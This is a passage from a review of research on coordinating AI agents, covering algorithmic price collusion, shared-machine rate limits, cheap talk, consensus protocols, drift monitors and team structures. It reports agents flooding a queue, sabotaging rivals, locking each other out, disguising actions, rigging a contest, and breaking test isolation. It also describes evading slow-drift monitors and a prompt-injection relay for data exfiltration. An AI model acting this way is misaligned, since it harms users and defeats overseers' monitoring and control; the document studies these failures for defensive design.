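The second rule also takes account of past prices. A seller that cuts its price becomes more visible, and stays so in later rounds unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. This makes it hard for rivals to punish the seller. Suppose that ten shops sell the product that costs $10, and collude at $20 to earn $100 a day each. One shop cuts its price to $12, the marketplace shows only that shop, and the margin is $2. To displace it, a rival would have to charge less than $10 and lose money on every sale. The shop can therefore earn $200 a day for as long as it holds its price, so leaving the cartel is more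 profitable however much it values future profits.

The simulated sellers' prices fell much further under this rule than under the simple one, even when the sellers cared a lot about the future. Customers' gains sometimes exceeded 75%. In the published version, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) explain that rules of this kind stop the algorithms from taking turns to serve customers and splitting the profits.

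The rule has drawbacks of its own. Two sellers with the same price may get very different numbers of customers because one cut its price first. A newcomer with slightly lower costs may be unable to displace the favoured seller. If the favoured seller's costs go up, it can't raise its price without risking its position. Customers still see fewer products than they would without the rule.

The marketplace must also want to adopt such a rule. Johnson and colleagues find that rules that help customers can also raise the marketplace's profits, but this depends on how the marketplace earns money. One that takes a percentage of sales might lose revenue when prices fall if customers don't buy enough more to make up for it. These results come from sellers that use Q-learning, and language-model sellers might coordinate in other ways.

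### The law on pricing algorithms

Competition law mainly targets agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and matching prices alone don't prove that sellers have conspired. Firms that tell their agents to agree on minimum prices would break this law, just as they would if their managers made the agreement. Two firms whose separate programs learn to punish price cuts are much harder to prosecute, because the firms may not have agreed to anything.

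Recent measures deal mostly with software that competitors share. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It forbids using these algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade or coercing others into adopting the algorithms' recommended prices. In November 2025, the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, from using competing landlords' current non-public data to set rents. Neither measure clearly applies to shops that each run their own agent and watch public prices.

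In a 2026 speech that Fish and colleagues quote, Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said that a company can't claim to take antitrust compliance seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. That standard would be hard to meet with language-model agents, because their prices can depend on a few innocuous-looking words in the prompt.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could obtain firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which is impossible with human managers. But in their own experiment, the programs' profits collapsed when they faced an unfamiliar competitor, so an inspector who tested one firm's program alone might see little sign of collusion. The test would have to include all the sellers' programs, with whatever each had learned about the others.

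## Language-model agents sharing machines, with rules for talking and taking turns

Language-model agents that write software or process data often share a computer, so they can use up its capacity, overwrite each other's files or stop each other's programs. Developers have tried rules that limit how often an agent may make a request, let agents exchange messages before they act, or set when a discussion should end. Most of the evidence dates from 2026, and much of it comes from small models or a single company.

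### Adapting without retraining

Q-learning agents adapt by updating their estimates. A language-model agent normally keeps the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training, throughout a task. It adapts through its context, the text the model reads before each decision, including its instructions, messages from other agents, tool results and any notes it has saved.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that changed in this way. All five ran on GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, without retraining. Each agent kept a database of questions and answers, and in each round it put five questions to another agent. Of the 50 questions, 40 had permanent answers and ten had answers that changed over time, like questions about the weather. Agents that saved every new answer and favoured recent ones kept changing throughout.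 Agents that saved an answer only when they had none for that question soon settled into fixed behaviour, but their accuracy on the ten questions with changing answers fell to about 20%, no better than chance, while the first group stayed much more accurate.

Convergence theorems don't carry over directly to language-model agents, because the theorems describe learners with a known update rule and most assume small steps. Nobody has a formula for how a language model's behavior changes as its input grows, and one message can immediately reverse its decision, so a designer has no learning rate to cap. A model's sampling temperature sets how randomly it picks each word, but this differs from the exploration rate in small games because it acts on words, not on the payoffs of actions. Results that depend only on the environment are safer to reuse. For example, a server that can handle 100 requests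 a second will struggle with 1,000, whether or not language models send them.

### A flooded queue

Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. One run isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but the incentive behind it is easy to reproduce.

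The following figures are illustrative and don't come from the experiment. Ten agents share a machine that runs one job at a time, and each job takes 10 seconds. When the machine is free, it accepts the next request that arrives. Handling any request, even to refuse it, takes the machine 3 milliseconds.

If ten agents each request a job once a second, each gets a tenth of the jobs. If one agent switches to 30 requests a second and the others stay at one, it sends 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the jobs. The others then have the same reason to speed up, as in high-frequency trading. Once all ten send 30 requests a second, each is back to a tenth of the jobs, but the machine spends 90% of its time handling requests.

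A rate limit stops the race by capping how often each agent may ask:

| Most requests per agent | Requests an hour | Jobs finished an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 a second | 1,080,000 | 36 |
| 1 a second | 36,000 | 346 |
| 1 every 10 seconds | 3,600 | 326 |
| 1 a minute | 600 | 225 |

A limit of one request a second restores nearly all the machine's output. Much tighter limits waste machine time in another way, because the machine sits idle after each job until an agent makes a request. At one request a minute, this idle time averages six seconds if agents make requests at random moments.

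The best limit also depends on the size of the group, as the safe learning rate did for drivers choosing between two roads. If 300 agents each send one request a second, the result is as bad as the original flood. An agent that can start copies of itself could get round a per-agent limit, so the operator would also need a limit for each user or for the whole group.

Taking turns works better than any of these limits. If each agent asks once and the machine serves agents in order from a list, agents gain nothing by asking more often, and the machine never has to wait for a request. It would finish almost 360 jobs an hour. The list needs its own rule, such as one place per agent, or agents would compete to fill it.

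Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. In the illustration, such an agreement would be fragile, because an agent that broke it would get most of the jobs. Having the queue reject excess requests would be safer. Any limit helps only if agents can't get around it. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI agents communicated with one another during a test that was meant to keep them isolated.

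### Copies that choose alike

Floods are more likely when all the agents react in the same way, and copies of one model often do. In an early version of an experiment where agents built a computer game together, Anthropic started 30 copies at the same time. Each had to name a branch (a separate line of work in a shared code project), and 18 picked the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. When a group of agents had to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

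If each of 30 agents has a 10% chance of making a certain mistake each day, and they err independently, about three make it on a typical day and all 30 practically never do. If they always choose alike, all 30 make it on about one day in ten and none do on the other days. The average is three a day in both cases, but a shared system has to withstand the days when all 30 make the mistake at once.

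Some collisions are easy to prevent. If every agent had to begin its branch names with its own number, no two agents' names could clash, and the rule would add almost no overhead. Agents that retry after a refusal could each wait for a random time so they don't all return at once. Shared errors of judgement are harder to prevent, because copies of a model that see the same facts tend to make the same choice. Youssefmir and Huberman's simulated agents stopped moving in unison when they could use different strategies, so mixing models or giving agents different information might help. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than its test groups did, since they will have different contexts and won't all run on its models. It still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation.

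### Three agents with incompatible tasks

Agents may also clash because their users want different things. Anthropic ran three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine. Each copy had to use a different programming language, so at most one could succeed. At first, none of the copies knew the others existed. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs with each model.

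With every model, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They protected their own work and sabotaged each other's, and the sabotage escalated. They interfered with each other's programs, removed each other's access and disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds: one agent won by force, by locking the others out; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or time ran out with the conflict still going on.

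| Model | Outcome of the 120 runs |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most settled within two hours |
| Mythos Preview | Most settled within two hours, in some cases by a lockout that the agents later reversed in favour of a truce |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, in some cases after a lockout |

Mythos 5 looks far better than the older models, but agents may still do serious damage before they reach a truce. Anthropic notes that its Mythos models often locked the other agents out before resolving the conflict, and that models better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner. If the machine had been running a real service, its users might have suffered before the conflict ended.

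In many of the runs that ended peacefully, the agents left notes apologising for their behaviour, removed the harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which version of the program ran best. One agent looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour its own language. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set. The group was then stable and coordinated, but two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, and nobody had consulted them.

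Two ordinary limits would probably have helped. The shared machine's owner could have withheld the control that let agents lock one another out, and could have required any agent that found its work undone by someone else to stop and ask. The second limit would interrupt useful work whenever the cause was harmless, but here a wrong guess led to hours of sabotage.

### Messages before each decision

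The three agents had no agreed way to declare their intentions before they acted. Game theorists call such declarations cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether these messages make language models behave more steadily.

The researchers used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Copies of the same model played in pairs for ten rounds, choosing action A or B in each. The four games included the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and "Harmony", in which A is better whatever the other player does. The researchers presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter between teammates. In half of the 19,200 pairs, both agents sent one sentence before each choice. The researchers measured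 how often an agent changed its action from one round to the next.

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages | Cases steadier, of 24 | Cases less steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% | 24 | 0 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% | 24 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% | 13 | 3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% | 10 | 2 |

Each case is one game presented in one way. The last two columns count only statistically significant changes. Across all 96 cases, average switching fell from 63.8% to 18.9%. Messages made behaviour significantly steadier in 71 cases and significantly less steady in five. All five presented the game as a social or team matter.

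Most Qwen and Granite agents simply alternated between A and B, so these two models switched in more than 90% of rounds. An agent that chose at random, with the same probabilities each round, would switch at most half the time on average. This odd pattern of alternation heavily affects the averages. In Harmony, both players get 5 if both choose A and nothing if both choose B. Yet without messages, both Qwen agents alternated throughout in 591 of 600 pairs. Most of these pairs alternated in step, so each agent earned 5 and 0 in turn when it could have earned 5 every round.

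An observer who knew the agents were strictly alternating could predict every move. So although the messages made play stable from round to round, they didn't necessarily make it easier to forecast. They also raised average earnings by between 0.4 and 1.0 points per round, depending on the game, mainly because both agents chose A more often.

To find out how messages work, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. If an agent chooses A with probability $p$ in one round and $q$ in the next, the chance that two independent choices differ is

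$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)+q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right measures how far the agent's probabilities move between rounds. The other two measure how undecided it is within each round. If an agent's probability of choosing A falls from 90% to 10%, it has an 82% chance of switching, with 64 percentage points coming from movement and 18 from indecision.

The partner's real message reduced Qwen's chance of switching by 12.9 points compared with no message. About two thirds of the reduction came from more decided choices and the rest from less movement. Unrelated text reduced the chance by 7.4 points, almost entirely through more decided choices, so part of the benefit may come from having any extra text. But when the same text appeared to come from the partner, switching became more likely than with no message, so Qwen's choices depend on what the partner seems to be saying. For Granite,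 the latest message made almost no difference, although messages throughout a game reduced its switching by over 70 points. Its steadiness may build up over several rounds or come from its own earlier messages.

An earlier experiment with the same models suggests that very short messages can be worse than none. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) used only the prisoner's dilemma and measured how far the group's average cooperation strayed from a smooth curve. When agents played in pairs, messages made cooperation significantly steadier in 17 of 24 cases. Lorè and Heydari then linked 50 agents in networks, where each sent one message to all its neighbours. Full sentences either made cooperation steadier or made no clear difference. One-word messages made Qwen and Gemma less steady than silence did in randomly linked networks, and Gemma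 was also less steady in networks with a few highly connected agents. Falcon became steadier with one-word messages in two of the three kinds of network. All these network effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with up to 0.40 in pairs.

Randomness in word choice doesn't explain all the exceptions. When Lorè and Heydari set the sampling temperature to zero, Falcon and Gemma were perfectly steady without messages, but both became unsteady with messages when the instructions presented the game as a social matter. The researchers suggest that friendly wording conflicts with payoffs that reward defection.

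Larger models may not benefit from messages in the same way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma at Anthropic, agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Messages can also stabilise behaviour that outsiders would rather disrupt, as happened when sellers had a private channel.

### Choosing one convention

Agents that exchange many messages may still follow different conventions. One may divide a problem into parts while another expects everyone to propose a full answer and debate it. Either method could work, but mixing them may not. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *DICE* that most systems specify what agents tell one another but not which convention they should adopt.

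Their remedy adds a bonus for variety to each agent's reward. The agent maximises

$$\text{expected reward}+T\times\Big(-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln \pi(a)\Big)$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$. The sum in brackets is the entropy of the agent's strategy, which is highest when it chooses all actions equally often. The bonus makes agents choose exactly as exploring Q-learners do, so the resting points are again quantal response equilibria. The weight $T$ may differ between agents and situations. If its smallest value exceeds a number that measures how strongly the agents affect one another, there is only one equilibrium.

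Xie and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each score 1 if both choose left, 0.7 if both choose right and 0 if they differ. There are three equilibria at low $T$, but only one when $T$ is above about 0.261, and in that one both agents usually choose left. Just above that point, each chooses left about 97% of the time and scores 0.95 on average. A simpler test in the paper guarantees a single equilibrium only when $T$ is above 0.425, where each agent chooses left about 85% of the time and the average score drops to 0.75. Using the simpler test to set $T$ would therefore lower the average score by about a fifth, even though a lower $T$ already gives a single equilibrium.

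The better equilibrium survives in this game, but the method guarantees only that a single equilibrium remains. In the stag hunt that Leonardos and Piliouras studied, the same kind of pressure led both hunters to the worse outcome.

The theory applies because DICE adds a learner with a known update rule. In one version, the language models stay fixed and a small trained component chooses settings for them, such as how randomly they pick words. In the other, training adjusts the models themselves. Xie and colleagues tested the first version on a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. After about 20 rounds of training, the condition for a single equilibrium held by their estimate, and the agents' losses then shrank steadily. Agents trained without the entropy bonus kept switching between equilibria. Agents that debated settled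 into hedging, which kept losing them points.

The evidence is weaker on six sets of reasoning and planning problems. Three agents under DICE averaged 79.8% with one attempt at each problem, compared with 78.5% for three agents with fixed settings. A single agent allowed several attempts, with a matching budget of generated text, averaged 77.9%. Learning to coordinate therefore added about 1.3 points. Even that gain may come from better settings rather than a single equilibrium, since Xie and colleagues could check their condition directly only in Hanabi. The calculation required too much computation for large models.

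### Deciding when a discussion is over

Agents that discuss a problem under shared rules also need a rule for when to stop. Many systems stop after a fixed number of rounds or as soon as a majority agrees. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* why a majority may be too weak a signal. In their example, two of three agents first answer 17 to a maths problem, and the third gives the correct answer, 13. After the agents read one another's reasoning, one switches from 17 to 13, making 13 the majority answer.

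Computer scientists have long had consensus protocols, which are procedures that let several machines agree on one value even if some of them fail. In the classic versions, a value is final once a majority has accepted it. Language-model agents may revise their answers after any exchange, so Ruan and colleagues designed a protocol called Aegean that also waits for the agreement to last:

1. One agent acts as leader and sends the task to all the others.
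2. Once a majority has answered, the leader sends those answers and the reasoning behind them to everyone.
3. Each agent produces a revised answer.
4. The process repeats until enough agents have given the same answer for a set number of rounds in a row.

In the example, if two agents must agree for two rounds, the switch from 17 to 13 restarts the count. The group stops only if 13 keeps its majority in the next round.

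Aegean also saves time, because the leader doesn't wait for every agent. Once enough agents agree, the system cancels the rest. On problems from a hard school mathematics competition, the slowest of three models took an average of 371 seconds per round and the fastest took 6. In tests on four sets of problems, Ruan and colleagues cut the average time by a factor of 1.2 to 20, while accuracy stayed within 2.5% of other methods.

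They also prove that the answers never get worse as the discussion continues. The proof assumes that an agent that has read several answers always produces one at least as good as the best of them. This assumption doesn't always hold in their own data. DeepSeek-R1, the stronger of two models, solved 70% of the competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker one, improved from 3% to 54% after seeing the stronger model's answers and reasoning, but it would have reached at least 70% if the assumption always held.

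Requiring agreement to last several rounds protects against temporary errors. If a wrong majority had a 30% chance of surviving each exchange, a rule requiring three rounds of agreement would accept it only 9% of the time, because it would have to survive two exchanges. The rule would do little against an error that discussion reinforces. Anthropic tested for this kind of error in groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and these together favoured the better one. After discussion, Mythos 5 groups voted for the better option about 85% of the time. Groups using other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. A protocol could require every agent to report what only it knows before anyone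 votes, which would lengthen discussions but address the cause of the error.

### Noticing slow drift

None of these rules guarantees that a group will go on behaving as it did in testing. Factories use control charts to catch machines that are going wrong, and Helm and colleagues adapted them to groups of agents. Their monitor regularly puts the same questions to every agent, converts the answers into numbers that reflect how similar they are, and combines these into one score for the group. It raises an alarm at time $t$ if the score $S_t$ satisfies

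$$|S_t-\hat\mu_t|>k\,\hat\sigma_t$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ and $\hat\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of the score over a reference period, and $k$, often 2 or 3, sets how unusual a score must be.

The choice of reference period matters most. When Helm and colleagues used a fixed period near the start, the chart raised repeated false alarms, because the agents were still learning from one another and the group's score moved away from its early range. Using the latest 200 steps instead eliminated most of the false alarms.

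The researchers then made one agent turn hostile at step 400, after which it answered the others with a meaningless phrase more and more often, up to 75% of the time. When the rate reached 75% within 10 steps, the chart flagged the attack. When the increase took 800 steps, the chart's limits shifted along with the group, and the score stayed mostly inside them. The other agents' accuracy fell slowly in that case and settled at a lower level than after the sudden attack.

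Once a steady drift has lasted for the whole reference period, an alarm set at 2 or 3 standard deviations will sound only by chance. If the score rises by $d$ at every step and the reference period covers the last $w$ steps, the average lags behind the current score by about $dw/2$. The rise also spreads out the scores in the reference period, giving them a standard deviation of about $dw/\sqrt{12}$. The current score is therefore only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, however fast it rises.

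Helm and colleagues prove that a hostile agent can evade any adaptive chart of this kind by changing slowly enough, although the amount it can shift the group is bounded. They conjecture that every monitor must either flag legitimate learning or miss slow attacks. Using a moving reference period for some questions and a fixed one for others would be a partial remedy. Answers about the weather should change, so they need moving limits. Forty of the 50 questions in the simulation had permanent answers, and a fixed limit on accuracy for those could catch a slow decline without penalizing agents for learning. This requires knowing the right answers in advance, which is easy for a test set but much harder for the open-ended work that people give to agents.

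## Assigned work against free choice, and what limits cost

A developer can divide open-ended work among agents in advance, which prevents clashes and duplicated effort. But the developer then has to guess which work will be useful, and agents held to the plan can't correct a bad guess.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic compared assigned work with free choice in a search for security flaws in open-source software. The usual method assigns separate agents to chosen sections of code, and they work in parallel without contact. In the alternative, 45 agents decided where to look in 15 projects. They had identical instructions, a virtual machine each and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new.

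The table gives the results for Mythos Preview. A token is a word or part of a word, and developers count tokens to measure how much text a model produces.

| | Assigned code, no contact | Free choice, shared forum |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 21 | 266 |
| Tokens | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| The same, counting only flaws in the assigned code | 3.2 | about 4.9 |

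The developers had confined the other agents to each project's core code, but roughly half of the flaws the free agents found lay outside it. This explains part of the free agents' apparent threefold lead in productivity. Within the core code, they found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, even counting the tokens they spent elsewhere. Anthropic treats the two groups' yields as comparable. One group found only 21 flaws, so chance could explain much of the remaining gap.

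Most of the advantage therefore came from searching more of the code. A developer might have gained much of that advantage without a forum by assigning agents to the rest of the code, but would have needed to suspect beforehand that the rest was worth searching.

The assigned agents added only 9 flaws to the 266 that the free agents found. Both methods found 12 of the same flaws, more than half of what the assigned agents found, so Anthropic is generous in calling the methods largely complementary. The free agents found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so with another 6.5 million tokens they would have found about 64 more.

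The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both groups missed. The free agents found 12 of the other group's 21 flaws, or 57%. They found about 133 flaws in the core code, so if that is also 57% of the total, the core code contains about 230. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The true number is probably higher, since both methods are likely to find the easiest flaws.

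The forum's contribution is hard to isolate because the free agents could also choose their targets and use four times as many tokens. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) draw on a proof by Ao and colleagues, which covers such cases, that nobody can attribute a difference in two systems' results to coordination if the systems also differ in the information they can reach. They tried to hold information fixed while comparing five ways of organising agents that forecast 100 prediction markets. No difference between any two of them was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For the bug search, a cleaner test would include agents with free choice but no forum.

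The free agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such coordination to outperform uncoordinated search. The results depend on the model, though, and a group of Opus 4.8 agents with the same freedom found 41 flaws. Assigned work is still useful when someone needs to know that an agent has examined every file, because free agents may never open files that look unpromising.

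### Building a game together

Larger software projects are harder than finding security flaws because the parts have to fit together. An agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. In one version, it told the agents to form teams. In another, it specified the teams, such as programming, artistic direction and play-testing. In a third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

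The instructions made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and a pace that no human could follow, so the experiment can't show whether a hierarchy would improve a project that agents could do well. But the result makes sense, because giving agents job titles doesn't prevent two of them from editing the same file.

The models differed much more. Anthropic measured what fraction of proposed changes the agents merged into the shared project, and how far they worked on the same files. For the second measure, it took the share of each file that other agents had written and averaged these shares, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another would score

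$$\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.2\times0.8}{0.9+0.2}\approx0.23$$

and an agent that kept entirely to its own files would score 0.

In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but they merged few of them because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, mainly because the typical agent didn't share its files. Dividing the work this way avoids conflict, as assigning it does, but nobody had planned how the pieces would fit together. A high merge rate alone is therefore not evidence of coordination, since agents can also achieve it by working separately. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their changes while sharing files to any real extent, and even they shared little in absolute terms.

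The merged fraction also fell as groups grew. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a related limit for agents that develop web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and in larger groups the tokens used for coordination outweighed the savings. However, an agent that uses fewer tokens isn't necessarily doing good work.

### When a team beats a single agent

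Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how the best way to organise agents depends on the task. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using nine models from three companies. They kept the tools and prompts the same and gave teams and single agents matching budgets. The teams had four forms:

- Independent agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers together without comparing them.
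- Centralised teams had a coordinator that divided the task and checked the results.
- Decentralised teams debated as equals.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator and also let the other agents talk to one another.

The changes in this table are relative to a single agent's success rate, so the first row means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
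| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

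On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The largest gains and losses depended on how well each task could be divided. In financial analysis, one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the firm's operations, and the coordinator combined what they found. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory and only the one that did the crafting was necessary.

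Teams also spend much of their effort messaging one another. A single agent took about 7 turns on average, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. When the budget is fixed, messaging leaves agents fewer turns to work on the problem.

Kim and colleagues propose that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45% of the problems. This rule matched the results in 15 of the 16 cases where a model was tested on the software or command-line tasks, though each case used only 20 problems. Office tasks were an exception, because debate still helped slightly when single agents solved 63%.

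The statistical support for the ceiling is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper calls the ceiling its most robust finding because one coefficient passed the strictest checks, but that coefficient only shows that teams do well on tasks where single agents do well. The coefficient that measures whether extra agents help less on such tasks did not pass those checks.

The paper reports that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, judging by the text the agents produced, not how often the teams were wrong. Across the six tasks, single agents failed 53% of the time, centralised teams 54% and independent teams 63%. Having a coordinator check the work helps, but an independent team still fails only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent. Independent agents do better at finding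 security flaws, where each flaw counts by itself and nobody has to combine the answers.

Kim and Liu (2026) wrote in *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, an early summary of the research, that their statistical model picks the best arrangement for 87% of unseen tasks. In the later version of the paper, the 87% applies only to new configurations within the six tasks, and predicting success rates on an entirely new task remained difficult.

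### Agents that complement one another

A team's success rate doesn't show whether its members contributed different things. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, developed a way to measure this and tried it on a guessing game. Ten agents each name a whole number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't talk, see one another's numbers or find out how many others are playing. If all ten guess the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can reach a target of 263 only if at least one agent guesses differently.

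Riedl's measure divides up the information that two agents' current guesses, $X_i$ and $X_j$, give about the pair's next guesses, $X'$:

$$I(X_i,X_j;X')=U_i+U_j+R+S$$

$U_i$ and $U_j$ are what an observer can learn only from agent $i$ and only from agent $j$. The redundancy, $R$, is what the observer could learn from either agent, and the synergy, $S$, is what the observer can learn only by looking at both. Two thermometers in the same room are almost entirely redundant. Two switches are synergistic if a lamp is on exactly when they are in different positions, because knowing one switch's position doesn't help predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both settles it.

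Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent an invented personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the others might do. Agents settled into the most distinct roles under the third prompt. Three agents' guesses, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only under that prompt. But success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts, and job titles similarly didn't improve results in Anthropic's games.

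Groups with both synergy and redundancy did better, though neither predicted success by itself. Each raised the other's effect on the odds of success by about 27%. Riedl argues that a group needs members who work toward the same goal but contribute different things. This fits the bug search, where the agents shared a goal and specialised in different flaws.

The evidence comes from one game. Synergy and success also develop together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. One of Riedl's tests for synergy was strongly significant when he pooled all the groups, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed it at the 5% level. A designer therefore couldn't rely on it to judge a particular team. Agents can also think too much about others. Those based on Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to reconcile their own search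 with the group's feedback.

### How a group leaves a poor convention

Agents that always do what has worked so far may never discover something better. A stag hunt with new payoffs shows why:

| | Second hunter: stag | Second hunter: hare |
|---|---|---|
| First hunter: stag | 5, 5 | 0, 2 |
| First hunter: hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose ten hunters each play against all the others in every round, and each picks whatever would have scored best against the others' last choices. If all ten hunt hare, a hunter who tried stag alone would get 0 from each game instead of 2. So nobody switches, and each hunter gets 2 per game forever, when each could get 5 if all ten hunted stag.

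Now suppose each hunter occasionally does the opposite of what looks best. Stag has the higher average payoff once at least four of a hunter's nine partners choose it, since $5\times\tfrac49\approx2.2$. If four hunters try stag in the same round, the other six switch to stag in the next, and all ten hunt stag in the round after that. The group would return to hare only if at least seven hunters deviated in the same round.

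| Chance that a hunter deviates | Average wait to leave hare | Average wait to leave stag | Average payoff per game while hunting stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | forever | forever | 5 |
| 1% | 500,000 rounds | 860 billion rounds | 4.92 |
| 5% | 1,000 rounds | 12 million rounds | 4.61 |

Hunters with a 5% chance of deviating give up about 8% of their earnings under the good convention, but they escape the bad convention about 500 times as fast as hunters with a 1% chance.

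Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published the general theory in 1993. In games with two conventions like this one, the group spends nearly all its time in the risk-dominant convention, the one that is harder to leave, as deviations become rarer. Here that is stag. In the first stag hunt, where stag was the better choice only if more than two thirds of a hunter's partners chose it, rare deviations would lead the group to hare and keep it there, even though the hunters would all do better if they all chose stag.

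Escape from a poor arrangement also depends on how many others each agent deals with. In a fully linked group of 100, about 40 hunters would have to deviate at once, which would practically never happen. In a ring, two neighbours are enough to start a change that spreads to everyone, as with the drivers who adopted a better side of the road. Copies of one language model may deviate together more often than independent agents would, which would make sudden changes more likely, both to better arrangements and to worse ones. Agents with fixed assignments never deviate, so they depend on someone outside the group to notice a better arrangement.

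### The case for bounded agents

Some researchers accept these drawbacks for the sake of safety. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 preprint, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should limit agents deliberately and build capable systems by combining many limited ones. These limits may be hard, such as a missing tool, a small memory or a ban on outside communication, or soft, such as a penalty for side effects. They accept that such systems have less general capability for the same amount of computing, and consider the loss well worth it. They don't claim that these systems are always better than one powerful model.

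Hyland and colleagues start from the observation that groups, such as firms and multicellular organisms, can do what no member can do alone. This is true of AI agents on some tasks, such as the financial analysis that Kim and colleagues studied, but not on the Minecraft planning, where every kind of team did worse than a single agent. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge the difference and would use a single agent when a task depends on keeping everything in view or on many steps in sequence. This exception makes their proposal more plausible but narrower, since open-ended research and long-term strategy may be such tasks.

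Hyland and colleagues start from the premise that an agent can't do harm without the means to do it. They warn against giving one business assistant access to private data, untrusted web pages and unrestricted outside communication, because a malicious web page could then instruct the assistant to send the data out. Their premise is strongest when the computer itself enforces the limit. For example, agents with incompatible tasks couldn't have locked one another out of a shared machine without permission to do so. The premise is weaker when the limit is on what an agent knows or how well it plans, because the same abilities often serve both useful and harmful purposes.

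Even reliable bounds on each agent may not limit what the group can do. Suppose the business gives each of its three kinds of access to a different agent. If the agents pass messages freely, the one that reads web pages can relay the malicious instruction to the one with the data, which hands the data to the one that sends email. The data then leaves the business even though each agent stays within its permissions. Hyland and colleagues cite research by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt on how people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe alone.

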